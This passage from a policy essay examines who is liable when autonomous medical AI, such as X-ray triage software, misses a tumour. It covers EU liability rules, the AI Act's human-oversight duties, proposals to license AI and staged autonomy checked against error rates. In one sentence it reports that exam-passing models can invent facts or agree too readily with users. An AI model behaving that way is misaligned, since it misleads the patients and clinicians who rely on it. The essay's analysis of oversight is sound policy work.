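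The X-ray case without a radiologist could already happen in Lithuania, where a Kaunas clinic lets ChestLink clear X-rays alone. Under the new rules, a patient there would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect harmed him, but not that the maker was careless. Software is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Several provisions make this easier than it is in most American courts:

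- Once the patient has made a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a patient who shows that a defect was likely can also benefit from a presumption.
- The maker cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient.
- A careless doctor does not reduce what the maker owes the patient, although the maker may be able to recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital afterwards.
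- Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, but patients have up to 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

The European rule on careless doctors matters most for sign-off. If the software was also defective, its maker cannot reduce the patient's claim by blaming the radiologist's reading, as an American maker can. A radiologist's hurried signature therefore protects a company less in Europe than in the United States.

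The maker also remains liable for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply a safety update, while the software is under its control. This liability gives the maker a reason to keep monitoring the software after the sale. The directive does not settle whether a miss within the published error rate is a defect, so national courts will have to decide.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped patients sue users of AI as well as its makers. A court could have ordered a hospital to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and could have presumed that a breach of certain duties caused the system's output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, seeing no prospect of agreement. Claims against hospitals and doctors therefore still depend on each country's own law. A patient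 may now find it easier to sue the maker of a faulty program than a hospital that gave its radiologist no time to check the program's output.

The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. Medical software that needs a certificate from a notified body counts as high-risk. Its maker must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, resisting automation bias and overriding it. The hospital must assign that oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.

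Those requirements address whether the overseer could know about an error and had the power to act. They do not expressly require that the overseer have enough time, though a regulator could reasonably read "support" to include it. They also do not clearly require a doctor to approve every X-ray. The Act requires two people to confirm each match made by certain facial-recognition systems, but it has no equivalent rule for medical devices. Oxipit considers the Act part of the reason a physician in Leiden must validate ChestLink's results. That reading may be stricter than the text, though Dutch medical law may require validation anyway.

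Hospitals and manufacturers were due to comply with the EU AI Act's high-risk rules for medical devices from August 2027, but an amending package called the Digital Omnibus delays this to August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply to them directly. If that happens, the oversight duty will depend on what the EU writes into its medical device rules.

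### Licensing software as a practitioner

Eric Bressman, who has criticised Utah's approach, proposes licensing AI somewhat as states license doctors. He argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that the FDA's rules suit software with a narrow task, such as reading one kind of scan. A generative model can interpret laboratory tests, adjust a dose and counsel a patient, which makes it more like a clinician. Licensing would combine testing before a model is used with ongoing supervision.

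Bressman thinks models should have to do more than pass a medical exam, because a model that does well on exams can still invent facts, agree too readily with the user or give erratic answers in practice. He also wants common national standards. State boards license American doctors, but national bodies oversee the schools and exams that the boards rely on. That system grew out of reforms after the Flexner Report of 1910 exposed how much the quality of medical schools varied. Bressman fears that Utah is repeating the earlier disorder by letting companies set their own benchmarks.

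Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act in Congress in January 2025. It would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state allows it and the FDA has authorised the software. Bressman wrote in April 2026 that the bill had not left committee. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho want to license AI medical services. Since January 2026, California has barred AI companies from suggesting that their systems hold a health-care licence.

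The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes licensing AI to practise medicine. An AMA (2026) resolution submitted in March proposed model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". In June the AMA adopted a policy that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously. The full title of its later *Who can be licensed as a physician?* includes the answer "Not AI". Doctors have an obvious interest in keeping software out of their profession, but licensing AI would also be difficult in practice.

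A state board can revoke a doctor's licence, and the fear of losing it affects how the doctor behaves. Software has no career or savings to lose, so the threat would have to influence the company behind it, which it certainly would. But if a board suspended a program after it missed a tumour and the patient died, every hospital in the state using the program would lose it on the same day. A board might hesitate to do that over one death, and hospitals that had dismissed their radiologists would press it not to. A licensing law could reduce this problem by letting the board restrict the software to certain patients or require human review for a time.

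Licensing software also does not ensure that injured patients are compensated. Malpractice law could judge licensed software by what a careful radiologist would have done, but someone able to pay damages would have to be liable for its errors. Compulsory insurance would meet that need, and the AMA's proposal for developers could too, although the AMA opposes the licences.

### Autonomy in stages, against measured error rates

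Utah already uses another approach with Doctronic and Legion Health, whose software is supposed to gain independence as doctors' reviews show that it can be trusted. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that the AMA's October framework for AI agents also requires evidence before they gain clinical authority. That is hard to reconcile with the AMA's June policy, unless by "clinical authority" the AMA means something less than full autonomy.

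For chest X-rays, a hospital might first have radiologists read every X-ray without seeing the software's result. If the software did well enough, they would stop reading the ones it cleared. The number of tumours matters more than the number of X-rays in judging the software. Software that catches only 95 per cent of tumours has slightly less than one chance in 20 of catching 59 in a row, so doing so would be fairly good evidence that it catches more than 95 per cent. If one X-ray in 200 shows a tumour, collecting 59 takes about 11,800 X-rays, far more than the 250 prescriptions in Doctronic's original agreement. A hospital as busy as Leiden's would need roughly six months.

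In this first stage, radiologists see the image, form their own opinion and have the authority to act on it, so patients are no worse off than before. The company has a strong incentive to improve its software, because a better record brings autonomy sooner. It also has a reason to seek easy cases and friendly reviewers, so an independent group should choose the cases and judge the results.

Once radiologists stop reading cleared X-rays, mistakes become much harder to find. Suppose the software clears 20,000 X-rays a year and misses four harmful tumours among them, while radiologists check a random 5 per cent. On average, they would find one missed tumour every five years. A larger sample would help, but it would use up the time the software was supposed to save.

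A better method is to match cleared patients against a cancer registry, much as breast-screening programmes count interval cancers. The hospital would learn of nearly every cleared patient who later developed lung cancer, though too late to help them. Radiologists could then reread those patients' X-rays mixed with normal ones, so that they did not know which patients had fallen ill. The hospital could also regularly test the software on old X-rays with known tumours, which would reveal a bad update within days.

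Staged autonomy needs a rule for restoring human review as well as for removing it. Neither the maker nor a hospital short of radiologists will be eager to restore review, so the agreement should set in advance how many missed findings trigger its return. The agreement must also specify who pays patients harmed in the meantime, because some will be injured even at an acceptable error rate.

### Utah's four long-term models

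In 2026, Utah's AI office presented the state's medical board with four models for permanent regulation and asked for help evaluating them. The State of Utah slides describe each model in a line or two. The last column of the table is an inference about how each model would handle the missed tumour.

| Model | The office's description | In the X-ray case |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative practice | AI works under a physician's collaboration and oversight | The supervising doctor would probably answer for the miss, even without having seen the X-ray |
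| Physician licensure | The FDA evaluates the AI's training, the state monitors a "digital residency", and the licensing division enforces standards afterwards | The state could restrict or suspend the software |
| Clinical trial framework | Evidence comes from structured, monitored trials | Trial monitors would record the miss and could stop the trial |
| AI lifecycle management | Oversight covers harm to patients, bias and changes in performance for as long as the AI is in use | The miss would count towards a decision to correct or withdraw the software |

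Collaborative practice is the easiest proposal to introduce, because states already let some nurse practitioners and pharmacists treat patients under an agreement with a doctor. It is also the most likely to recreate the problem with sign-off. A doctor who supervises a nurse can get to know that nurse's work, but software might clear thousands of X-rays a day under one doctor's name. The arrangement would be fairer if the doctor received the software's error rates, had paid time to study them and could stop it.

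The licensure model is close to Bressman's proposal, except that a single state would run the residency. It would also need the FDA to evaluate the software first, but the agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah's pilot. The trial framework would produce the best evidence, but a trial ends, and updates can change the software afterwards. Lifecycle management covers that later period, so the two would work better together than alone.

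None of the four descriptions covers who would compensate the patient. The slides list liability separately, among the subjects that people consulted by the office had asked it to examine. Anderson said in October that Utah was considering shared liability. Under shared liability, the state would have to decide whether the man with lung cancer could collect the full amount from the company, the hospital or the doctor alone, or would have to prove each one's share.
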